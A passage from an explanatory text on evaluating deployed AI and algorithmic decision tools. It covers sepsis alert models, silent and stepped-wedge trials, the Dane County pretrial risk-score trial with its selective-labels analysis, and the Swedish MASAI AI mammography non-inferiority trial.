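They then graded individual predictions. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. Graded this way, the model had an average AUC of 0.62 and a positive predictive value of 4 percent, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

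The per-patient method overstates the model's performance because it uses information that ward staff don't have at the time. It uses hindsight to select the eight hours before sepsis, and it discards any earlier false alarms for the same patient. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the model had fewer chances to raise a false alarm about them.

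The fall in AUC at Tufts may be larger than other hospitals should expect. Wong and colleagues also graded individual scores and found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, though their hospitals had tuned the model. They also pooled scores from all hours, whereas Tuttle and colleagues averaged the AUCs for each hour of the stay. Pooling probably raises the AUC, because both high scores and sepsis are most common soon after admission. The low positive predictive value is more consistent, at 3 to 5 percent in the four systems and 4 percent at Tufts.

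Clinicians receive alerts one at a time and have to decide whether to act on each one when it arrives. Grading individual predictions comes closer to that experience, but a patient whose score stays high for three hours produces 12 high scores and perhaps only one message on the screen. The best unit is the alert as staff receive it, after any muting. Grading per patient makes more sense if the response happens once per stay, such as adding the patient to a watchlist.

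Calculating positive predictive value per patient rather than per prediction can change whether a hospital deploys the model. If a hospital had required a value of at least 10 percent, the Tufts results would have passed per patient and failed per prediction, with the same software, patients and operating threshold. A deployment threshold for repeated alerts is incomplete unless it specifies the unit and how early an alert can come and still count as correct.

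Muting can also do harm. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the average AUC fell to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger false alarms early on, and the mute can then block alerts in the hours when they would be useful. The calculation does not account for the possibility that a clinician who saw the first alert might still be watching the patient. But a hospital that tests a model without muting and then adds muting to spare its staff repeated alerts is using a process it has not tested.

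### A silent trial, step by step

The Tufts data came from a model running in the background, much as one would in a planned silent trial. *The silent trial* describes such a trial in enough detail for others to copy it. Jethro Kwong and colleagues at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children ran it on the kidney ultrasound model whose AUROC fell from 0.90 on past data to 0.50 on live patients.

The researchers had trained the model on images from 294 patients and held back a random fifth of the data for testing. They chose a threshold intended to catch 90 percent of obstructed kidneys, because they considered missed cases especially harmful. From August to December 2020, the clinic treated infants as usual. A separate team ran the model on the ultrasound images from each visit and recorded its predictions, which the clinicians never saw. The team later checked the predictions against which children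 had needed surgery.

The first silent trial included 523 kidney records from 150 patients. The model's sensitivity was 100 percent and its specificity was zero. It flagged every kidney as obstructed, so every family would have received a warning if the clinic had been using it.

Nearly all of the loss came from the image format. The original images were JPEG files, and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, the AUROC rose to 0.84, or 0.85 if the model was also given each child's age and the side of the kidney. Age and side also differed from the earlier data, but adding them without changing the image format raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

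The repaired model scored 0.85 on the data the team had used to find the fault, which is weak evidence that the repair would last. The team therefore retrained the model on the old and new data combined and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidney records from 202 patients, where the AUROC was 0.91.

The operating results were less impressive. In the second trial, the model flagged 97 percent of obstructed kidneys but also 46 percent of the others. With 75 obstructed kidneys and 636 others, that means about 73 correct flags and 293 false ones, a positive predictive value of 20 percent. Whether this is acceptable depends on what a flag leads to. Another ultrasound would be a small burden compared with missing an obstruction, but some further tests for these infants involve radiation and a catheter.

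The trial also showed that a new user could get a prediction in under a minute. Of 44 patients and families who answered a questionnaire, 68 percent supported using AI in their care, and some of the others worried that it would replace their contact with the doctor.

A model's measured accuracy on live cases often differs from its accuracy on past data, both in hospitals and elsewhere. Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, for example, did worse on live applications. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) silently ran 12 models at Stanford that predicted laboratory results. The models' live performance differed from the estimates based on past data. One reason is that developers usually train on a research copy of the records, which has gone through several conversions since the hospital entered the data. Another is that they sometimes exclude patients based on information that isn't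 available at the time of prediction. Corbin and colleagues recommend basing the final decision to deploy on the silent results where possible.

In a silent trial, the model's flags are hidden, so they cannot influence the surgeon whose decision later serves as the correct answer. Hiding them also means that the trial tests only the model, not how staff respond to it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's sepsis alerts in 2023, a figure that no silent trial could have produced. Corbin and colleagues write that the ultimate test of a medical model is its causal effect on a clinical or operational outcome. Measuring that effect requires letting someone see the output.

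### TREWS and the patients whose alerts doctors confirmed

The best-known study of clinicians' responses examined the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University. When TREWS raises an alert, a clinician opens a page in the patient's record and confirms or rejects sepsis, so the software records how the clinician responded and how quickly.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* gives figures for TREWS at five hospitals. The system raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters, about one for every 15. Clinicians evaluated 73 percent of the alerts within three hours and 89 percent overall. They confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated. The system's sensitivity was 82 percent. These numbers suggest that staff respond to alerts if there are few enough of them and a fair share are right, though a clinician's confirmation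 is a judgment, not an independent diagnosis.

The researchers then studied 6,877 sepsis patients whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After statistical adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest, a relative reduction of 18.7 percent. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, which reports these figures, notes that the clinicians' responses were not randomized, so other differences between the patients could explain the result.

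Every patient in this comparison had an alert. The comparison is between patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed quickly and the rest, so it does not directly measure what would have happened without TREWS.

An invented example shows how the result could arise even if the alerts did nothing. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis all trigger an alert. In 600 of them the illness is obvious, and 12 percent die. In the other 400 it is puzzling, and 22 percent die because doctors struggle to find the right treatment. Clinicians promptly confirm 80 percent of the obvious cases but only 40 percent of the puzzling ones. Mortality is then 14.5 percent among the 640 patients with a prompt confirmation and nearly 19 percent among the other 360. Prompt confirmation appears to save about four lives per hundred patients, but the difference arises only because the promptly confirmed group contains a larger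 share of obvious cases.

The TREWS study adjusted for differences between patients, which would remove this effect if the records captured how puzzling each case was. The records may not capture that well, and they may also miss how busy the ward was. An overworked team may be slow to answer alerts and slow to do everything else. The comparison could also understate the benefit of responding quickly, if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death. The study supports the idea that a prompt response helps, but a hospital deciding whether to switch the alerts on needs a comparison with patients whose alerts stayed hidden.

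### Randomized trials of visible alerts

Such comparisons are uncommon. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies of sepsis alerts measured what happened in real care, and one of those was the TREWS study.

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2025) reports the largest recent trial. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues installed a sepsis alert in 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals and initially left it silent. About every two months, they made it visible in another randomly chosen group of wards until all of them had it. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, follows naturally from a silent trial. The alert used a simple rule rather than a learned model. It fired when a patient had at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure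 or an altered mental state.

The visible alerts changed what staff did. Critical Care Reviews reports in its analysis of the trial that nurses acknowledged 73 percent of alerts on the screening wards, compared with 12 percent on the control wards, where some alerts were visible after patients moved between wards. Within 12 hours of an alert, 14.4 percent of patients on the screening wards received intravenous fluids, compared with 6.8 percent on the control wards.

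The alerts' effect on deaths is harder to interpret. Among 60,055 patients, 3.2 percent of those on wards with visible alerts died in the hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1 percent of those on other wards. After adjustment, however, the risk of death was 15 percent lower with the alerts. Both results can be right, because in a stepped-wedge trial the visible alerts come mostly in the later months. This trial ran through the COVID-19 pandemic, and 11.8 percent of patients on wards with visible alerts had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2 percent of the others. If patients were getting sicker over time, a similar death rate could reflect a benefit from the alerts. But the apparent benefit then depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

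Patients on the screening wards also had more emergency resuscitation calls, more new kidney dialysis and more infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic use. More treatment may have caused some of these increases. If a hospital had set both a target for reducing deaths and a limit on harm, it might have found that the alert met the target but exceeded the limit.

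*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a trial of alerts from learned models that found no benefit. Four children's emergency departments introduced the alerts in a stepped-wedge design. The alerts identified children at high risk of septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. Among the 1,331 analyzed visits in which staff suspected sepsis, children received antibiotics and fluids within an hour of that suspicion in 39.0 percent of visits with the alerts and 38.9 percent without them.

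The margin of error was too wide to rule out a substantial benefit or harm. The main measure may also have missed the most plausible benefit, earlier suspicion of sepsis, because it started the clock only when staff suspected sepsis. But earlier suspicion should have meant fewer children going into shock, and the trial found no sign of that either. Staff nevertheless described the alerts as valuable and unobtrusive, so the system would have seemed successful in a pilot that relied on their opinion. The departments were still using the alerts six months later.

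*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two other randomized studies with better results, at least for the speed of treatment. At a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 percent, although the median wait fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. In an emergency department elsewhere, an alert also notified a pharmacist automatically. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of the hospital over the following four weeks. The trial tested the alert and the pharmacist together, so a hospital that used only the alert might not see the same gain.

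Hospitals that cannot randomize sometimes compare deaths before and after introducing an alert, but this can mislead because deaths may change for other reasons. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (2026) examined four English hospital groups that had introduced digital sepsis screening. Deaths among patients with serious infections fell in all four. After adjusting for changes in the patients and for earlier trends, the researchers could link the fall to the alerts in only one.

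A better alternative is to compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold. If the alert fires at a score of 60, patients who score 59 and 61 are nearly alike, but only the second group gets an alert, so a sudden difference in their outcomes probably comes from the alert and the response to it. One study in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* used this method on a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate, where a high score prompted a nurse and a doctor to discuss the patient. The share of patients who needed escalated care was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold than just below it. The method needs many patients near the threshold, and it cannot show what an alert does for patients with much higher scores. It also works only if staff cannot move a score across the threshold and no other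 treatment starts at the same score.

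## Pretrial risk scores: comparing judges with and without the algorithm

If a judge keeps someone in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have behaved after release, so a tester cannot simply count the judge's mistakes. A hospital testing a sepsis alert usually avoids this problem because it finds out which patients developed sepsis, whether or not the alert went off. Researchers ran a randomized trial of a pretrial risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin, and later worked out how to compare judges with and without the score despite the missing outcomes.

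### The score and the decision it feeds

After an arrest, a judge holds a first appearance hearing to set the terms of the person's release while the case is pending. In Dane County the main choice is between a *signature bond* (a signed promise to return to court) and *cash bail* (money the person must deposit before leaving jail). Court commissioners make these decisions there, though most of the research calls them judges.

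The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points system meant to help with this choice. Staff score each person on age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. The PSA gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, plus a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that the PSA's weights seem to come from logistic regression, a long-established statistical method.

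Imai's (2025) lecture slides, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, list the points used to calculate pretrial risk scores. A 21-year-old with a pending charge, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date in the past two years would get 7 points for the risk of new crime: 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction, 1 for the missed date and 2 for age. Those 7 points convert to a score of 5. The same record gives 4 points for the risk of missing court, which convert to a score of 4. If the current charge were for a violent offense, the person would also get a violence flag.

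A second formula, the Decision Making Framework, combines the scores with local policies and resources to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The judge may ignore the recommendation. The judge also has information that the PSA lacks, including a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes details of the person's job and family. In one hearing that PBS Wisconsin reported, the prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail for a man with three pending misdemeanor cases and a missed court date. The commissioner called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, in line with the PSA.

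### The Dane County trial

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe was the first real-world randomized trial of pretrial risk scores in criminal courts. A clerk numbered new cases in sequence, and staff printed the scores, the recommendation and the supporting history for the judge only if the case number was even. Only the clerk knew the upcoming numbers, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group.

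The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published analyses use an interim dataset of 1,891 people, counting only each person's first hearing. The researchers tracked whether each person missed a court date, was charged with a new crime, or was charged with a new violent crime. The table gives the decisions and the results for new crime, using the counts published by Imai. The percentages are shares of each group.

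| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |

Showing judges the score changed which people got cash bail but barely changed how many did. When the PSA's recommendation was cash bail, judges imposed it in 43 percent of cases without seeing the score and 52 percent after seeing it. When the recommendation was a signature bond, they imposed cash bail in 15 percent of cases without the score and 11 percent with it.

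The last row of the table also shows that judges agreed with 76 percent of the recommendations they saw and 70 percent of those they had not seen, so showing the score accounts for only about 6 points of the agreement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi overstate the tool's influence when they write that judges who saw the score followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time, because that figure comes from the cases where judges had not seen it.

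### Why the judge's errors are hard to count

A judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who goes on to commit a crime, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved on a signature bond. Court records show the first error but not the second, because the second depends on what the person would have done under a decision the judge did not make. This is the *selective labels problem*, in which the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Even when people pay their bail and leave jail, their behavior shows only what they do with money at stake.

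The problem also affects lenders. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a small-loans company that had repayment data only for applicants its loan officers had approved. He could check whether a model was right to reject someone the officers had approved, but not whether it was right to approve someone they had rejected.

A tester who ignored the problem and looked only at released people would favor the strictest judge, because a judge who released only the ten safest people in a county would have an excellent record while keeping everyone else in jail. A tester could instead assume that people given bail would have behaved like released people with the same criminal history. That assumption fails if judges respond to information missing from the data, such as details in the police officer's account, because the two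 groups then differ in ways the tester can't see.

### How random assignment removes the unknown

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that a trial can still measure the *difference* in errors between judges with and without the score. Let D = 1 if the judge imposes cash bail and 0 if the judge allows a signature bond. Let Y(0) = 1 if the person would commit a new crime on a signature bond and 0 if not. Let Y = 1 if the person actually committed a new crime and 0 if not, so Y = Y(0) whenever D = 0. Let Z = 1 if the judge saw the score and 0 if not.

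Everyone who would behave on a signature bond either gets one or gets cash bail needlessly. The rate of needless bail in either group is therefore the share of people who would behave, minus the share who got a signature bond and did behave:

needless bail = P(Y(0) = 0) − P(D = 0, Y = 0 | Z).

Nobody knows the first term. But a coin toss, or in this case the last digit of a case number, decided who went into which group, so the share of people who would behave is the same in both, apart from chance. When we subtract one group's rate from the other's, the unknown term cancels:

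change in needless bail = P(D = 0, Y = 0 | Z = 0) − P(D = 0, Y = 0 | Z = 1).

Both remaining terms are in the table, so the change is 52.4 − 53.1, or about −0.7 percentage points. The unknown term affects the rates of needless bail but not the difference between them. If 70 percent of arrested people would commit no new crime on a signature bond, needless bail is 17.6 percent without the score and 16.9 percent with it. If the share is 60 percent, the rates are 7.6 and 6.9 percent, which also differ by 0.7 points.

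The other error can be counted directly from court records, which show how many people got a signature bond and then committed a crime. That share fell from 22.4 percent without the score to 21.3 percent with it. Adding the two changes gives about 1.7 fewer wrong decisions per 100 cases with the score, which is well within the margin of error of about 7 either way. A county that considers one error worse can weight the two before adding them, as in the earlier formula for the operating threshold.

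The calculation assumes that the score affects people's behavior only through the judge's choice between the two kinds of bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues warn that this assumption could fail if a judge tells the arrested person about the recommendation. The commissioner in the PBS Wisconsin report did mention the PSA aloud, but that seems unlikely to have changed anyone's behavior much. Supervision is probably a bigger concern, because the framework also recommended how closely to supervise people after release, and the analysis ignores such conditions. If judges who saw the score ordered more check-ins, a drop in crime could come from the check-ins instead of better bail decisions.

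It also assumes that judges do not carry habits from cases with the score into cases without it, the weakness that Wang and Baiocchi identified in this kind of design. Carryover would make the two groups look more alike than they should. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their data to first arrests to reduce this risk, and the earlier analysis found no sign of carryover.

### Why the algorithm alone gets a range

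The trial has no group in which the PSA decided by itself, because no court let it do so. But the PSA's recommendation is available for every case, so researchers can ask what would have happened if judges had always followed it.

In an invented example, judges decide 100 cases without the score, and researchers compare their decisions with the algorithm's recommendations.

| | Judge gave a signature bond | Judge gave cash bail |
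|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommended a signature bond | 50 | 10 |
| Algorithm recommended cash bail | 20 | 20 |

In the 70 cases where the judge and the algorithm agree, both are right or both are wrong, so these cases do not affect the comparison. In 20 cases the judge gave a signature bond against the algorithm's advice, and court records show the result. Suppose 6 of these people committed a crime and 14 did not. Following the algorithm would have corrected 6 errors and introduced 14, a net increase of 8.

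The judge set cash bail for 10 people for whom the algorithm recommended a signature bond, and no one can observe what they would have done if released on one. If none of them would have committed a crime, following the algorithm would have prevented 10 errors, and if all of them would have, it would have added 10. So the algorithm alone makes between 2 fewer and 18 more errors per 100 cases than the judge, and no amount of data from this group will narrow that range. When the two kinds of error count equally, the range's width is always twice the number of unknown cases.

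A range like this can still show whether the judge or the algorithm does better if one kind of error counts for more. Suppose a needless bail counts as 2 units of harm and a release followed by a crime counts as 1. In the 20 cases with known results, the algorithm adds 28 units and removes 6, a net increase of 22. In the 10 unknown cases, it could remove at most 20 units or add at most 10. The algorithm therefore does between 2 and 32 units more harm than the judge, so the judge does better whatever those 10 people would have done.

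In the real data, judges without the score imposed cash bail against the recommendation in 89 of 943 cases. When both kinds of error are weighted equally, the simplest version of this calculation gives a range about 19 percentage points wide. D'Amour explains how Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow it by using both groups in the trial. Judges who see the score release some people whom other judges would not, and those people's outcomes limit the possibilities for the unknown cases. Where the law allows it, trials can also include a group in which the AI decides alone. The later section on AI agents discusses how to test against both baselines as efficiently as possible.

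### Results for the judge, the score and both together

Showing judges the score did not significantly change either type of error for any of the three outcomes. This was also true for men, women, white people and non-white people separately. In an earlier analysis, Imai and colleagues found signs that the score made judges more lenient toward women and stricter toward high-risk men, but they presented this only as suggestive.

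The PSA alone recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while judges imposed it in 25 percent, so following the PSA would have led to considerably more needless bail. The difference in how many people would have committed crimes after release was generally too small to be significant. An earlier version of the paper, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), reports similar results for missed court dates and violent crime.

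Whether this makes judges better overall depends on how bad each kind of error is relative to the other. For new crime, judges did better than the PSA alone if a needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. For missed court dates, the figure was 1.63. Many people would consider a new crime worse than a needless bail, and under that weighting the data do not show that either does better. For violent crime, judges did better even if the crime is almost three times as bad as a needless bail. This is partly because only about 5 percent of cases involved a new violent crime, so a stricter system mostly recommends bail for people who would not have committed one. The PSA alone did not do better than judges at any weighting tested, from 1 to 100 up to 100 to 1.

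The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3 and told it to decide as a Dane County judge. It too imposed much more needless bail than the real judges did. The result doesn't show how a current model would do, and Llama 3 had none of the police reports or arguments that the judges had. But the experiment shows that researchers can use this method to test a new algorithm on the old cases without running another trial.

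These results come from about 40 percent of the cases in the trial, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out effects that a county would care about. Based on the counts in the table, the score could have reduced needless bail by as much as 5 percentage points, which would be a large effect because only 25 percent of people got cash bail. The full trial makes a large benefit less likely. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that 28 percent of people in the group with the score committed a new crime, compared with 27 percent in the other group. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly between the groups either.

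### Is the score useless, or do judges fail to use it?

The Dane County result is in line with other research. In a non-systematic review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI tools have so far had "at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions", and that judges often override them. One analysis of 22 observational studies found less incarceration and slightly less reoffending where courts used risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Nearly all the research comes from the United States.

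A null result in a trial that gives judges a risk score could mean that the score contains little useful information, or that it contains plenty and judges ignore it. Neither the trial's main result nor a test of the model alone can distinguish between these explanations. Comparing the judges' decisions with those based on the score alone helps, because if judges were ignoring good advice, following it every time should have produced better decisions.

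In Dane County, there is no sign that full compliance with the algorithm would have helped. It would have increased the use of cash bail by more than 40 percent, and much of it would have been unnecessary. The judges' partial compliance did not help either. Griffin and colleagues found that for people with a new-crime score of 5, judges gave signature bonds in 45 percent of cases when they saw the score and 58 percent when they did not. This change had no detectable effect on crime.

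Griffin and colleagues suspect that the PSA did not separate high-risk people from low-risk people well in this county. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores for missing court did so only modestly more often than those with low scores. This evidence also has a selective labels problem. If judges released mainly the high-scoring people who seemed reliable for other reasons, the score would look less informative than it is.

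The case that judges waste good advice is stronger in other studies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a machine-learning model, applied to past bail cases, could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. These gains are simulated, mostly measured by missed court dates, and assume judges would follow the model's recommendations. A study of 62 judges who used a risk tool found that some did better than its recommendations, apparently because they made good use of facts the tool did not have, while others overrode it for poor reasons, such as an out-of-state address. Requiring every judge to follow the tool would therefore improve some judges' decisions and make others' worse.

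The two explanations lead to different decisions about deployment. If a score provides little information, a county should drop or replace it, and training judges to trust it would do harm. If judges are ignoring a good score, the county should change how it presents the score, for example by showing it only where it helps, and then test again. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that judges should see the PSA only for people with high scores on both scales and the violence flag, but this would reduce wrong decisions about new crime by only about one percentage point.

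Feedback is another option. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people learn how far to rely on an AI when they see the correct answer after each case, and that the usual study design may partly explain why people and AI have done poorly together. In bail hearings, however, selective labels limit what judges can learn. A judge may hear that someone released last month faces a new charge, but will never find out whether someone given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble without it.

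On the evidence so far, the Dane County score seems to have had little to add, and I doubt it would have helped much even if judges had followed it more often.

A county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020, four years before the final report. After the report came out, the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still described the PSA as a tool that commissioners may use. The county had set no deployment threshold, so a finding of no benefit and no harm did not oblige it to act.

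### What counts as a correct decision

Each of these comparisons defines a correct decision by a single outcome, but a judge has several aims. Wisconsin law tells judges to consider the risk of missed court dates, the risk of new crime and the person's ties to the community. The researchers analyzed three types of misconduct separately. If a judge sets cash bail for someone who is very likely to skip court but unlikely to commit a crime, the analysis of new crime counts that bail as needless. Counting any of the three types as a bad outcome would fix this, but it would treat a missed court date and a violent assault as equally serious.

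The definition also ignores whether bail prevents crime. It counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have committed a crime on a signature bond, even if the person pays the bail and commits the crime anyway. Of the 238 people who got cash bail from judges without the score, 53 were later charged with a new crime. Griffin and colleagues estimate that bail would change the behavior of only about 5 percent of arrested people. If that is right, most of the bail decisions that the method counts as correct prevented nothing, and even a perfect risk score could not have reduced misconduct by much.

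The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) may have reduced the use of bail, though a county may not need a risk score to do that. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more people after adopting the PSA along with other policy changes, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. The study cannot separate the effect of the score from the effects of the other changes.

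Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that whether a decision is correct may depend on what the person would do under each option. Imai and colleagues' earlier analysis accounted for this by distinguishing people whom bail would stop from offending, people who would offend either way, and people who would not offend either way. That analysis needs stronger assumptions because nobody can observe which group a person belongs to. It also found little overall effect.

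The objection weakens the claim that judges beat the PSA more than it weakens the finding that the PSA did not help them. A judge is not making a prediction error by accepting some risk of crime so that a parent can keep a job, or by setting bail for reasons that have nothing to do with new crime. Grading such decisions as predictions can make a judge look better or worse than an algorithm for reasons unrelated to skill. But the hope in Dane County was that the PSA would reduce misconduct, reduce time in jail or make treatment fairer, and the full trial found no significant improvement in any of these.

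## AI in breast cancer screening: a trial with limits set in advance

Researchers in southern Sweden set limits before testing AI in breast cancer screening. Dane County's trial was careful, but the county had not decided beforehand what result would make it drop the score. The Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), could be stopped early if the AI-supported process found too few cancers, and it would fail unless the data ruled out a large increase in cancers that surfaced between screening rounds.

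European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read every screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that the second reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. But many countries are short of breast radiologists, and nearly all the mammograms they read are normal. The researchers wanted to know whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

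### The process under test

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to AI-supported or standard reading. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists looked at the marks only after reading the image without them. Radiologists were instructed to recall women in the top 1 percent of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists made every final decision. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

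The radiologists could see the risk score while they read the mammograms. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence them, so that they would raise fewer false alarms where cancer was rare and miss fewer cancers where it was common.

Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, the software gave a score of 10 to 2,875, and screening found cancer in 208 of them. If the clinic had recalled everyone with that score, about 7 percent of those recalled would have had cancer. The radiologists recalled 416 of these women, and half of those had cancer. They also overruled the software on most of the women it ranked in the top 1 percent for risk, recalling only 189 of 490.

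MASAI therefore tested the workflow as a whole, and its results do not show how much the sorting, the visible scores, the marks or the recall instruction each contributed. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which, so habits from one group could have carried over into the other.

### A minimum detection rate

Removing the second reader from more than 90 percent of mammograms could have led to missed cancers. The researchers therefore planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women. The AI group's detection rate had to be above 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5, and they could halt the trial if it was not.

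The AI group's rate was 6.1 per 1,000 (95 percent confidence interval 5.4 to 6.9), compared with 5.1 per 1,000 in the control group, and the trial continued.

The AI-supported process cleared the limit easily, but the limit was loose. A rate of 3.5 per 1,000 would also have cleared it, even with screening finding 30 percent fewer cancers than usual. The check also came late, when the AI group already had 40,000 women. At a rate of 3 per 1,000, screening would have found about 120 cancers among them by then, instead of the usual 200. By the standard formula, roughly 32,000 women across both groups would have given an 80 percent chance of telling a rate of 3 from a rate of 5, so the researchers could have checked much earlier. They did monitor the overall recall rate throughout, because a drop could have meant that screening was missing cancers.

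### Interval cancers and the 20 percent margin

The detection rate counts only the cancers that screening finds. To measure how many it misses, the researchers counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram, and others grew quickly afterward. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening.

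MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, in which the new process passes only if the data rule out the possibility that it is worse than the old one by a preset margin or more. Researchers use this design when the new process has some other advantage, such as less work. Finding no significant difference would not be enough, because even a large difference may not reach significance in a small trial. The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), set the margin at 20 percent more interval cancers than in the control group.

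*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final result. The table combines that result with earlier counts from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and the numbers of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
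|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Dividing 1.55 by 1.76 gives a ratio of 0.88, or 12 percent fewer interval cancers with AI. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with a range from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. AI-supported reading passed the test because the upper end is below 1.20. Showing that it was better than double reading (*superiority*) would have required an upper end below 1.00.

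The 12 percent reduction is the best single estimate, but a difference of 11 cancers between groups this large could easily be due to chance. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless treats the reduction as an established improvement.

The trial also passed narrowly. With two more interval cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI group (84 instead of 82), the upper end of the confidence interval would have been 1.21, and the trial would have failed. This calculation uses the standard formula for a ratio of two rates, which reproduces the published interval.

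### Who chose 20 percent

The researchers chose the margin themselves. Kristina Lång and Aldana Rosso designed the trial with input from two colleagues, and the registration appeared three days before the first woman took part. In their 2023 report, the researchers write that they set the margin in view of "the interplay of screen-reading workload and the number of interval cancers". This explains why they allowed some increase, but not why they chose 20 percent instead of 10 or 30.

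The margin allowed up to 20 percent more interval cancers than in the control group, which at that group's rate would be about 35 more per 100,000 women. For the same number of women, AI-supported reading saves about 92,000 readings, or some 1,800 hours if a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume. The margin therefore allowed up to one additional interval cancer for roughly every 50 hours of reading saved. Radiologists could spend those hours on other patients, so the trade may be reasonable, but the women being screened might have chosen a different margin.

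The next table shows what other margins would have required. The middle column gives the most interval cancers the AI group could have had and still passed, assuming the same 93 in the control group. The last column gives the approximate trial size needed for an 80 percent chance of passing if the two ways of reading were really equal.

| Margin | Most interval cancers allowed in the AI group | Women needed if the two are equal |
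|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83 | 540,000 |
| 15% | 79 | 910,000 |
| 10% | 75 | 2 million |
| Superiority | 68 | |

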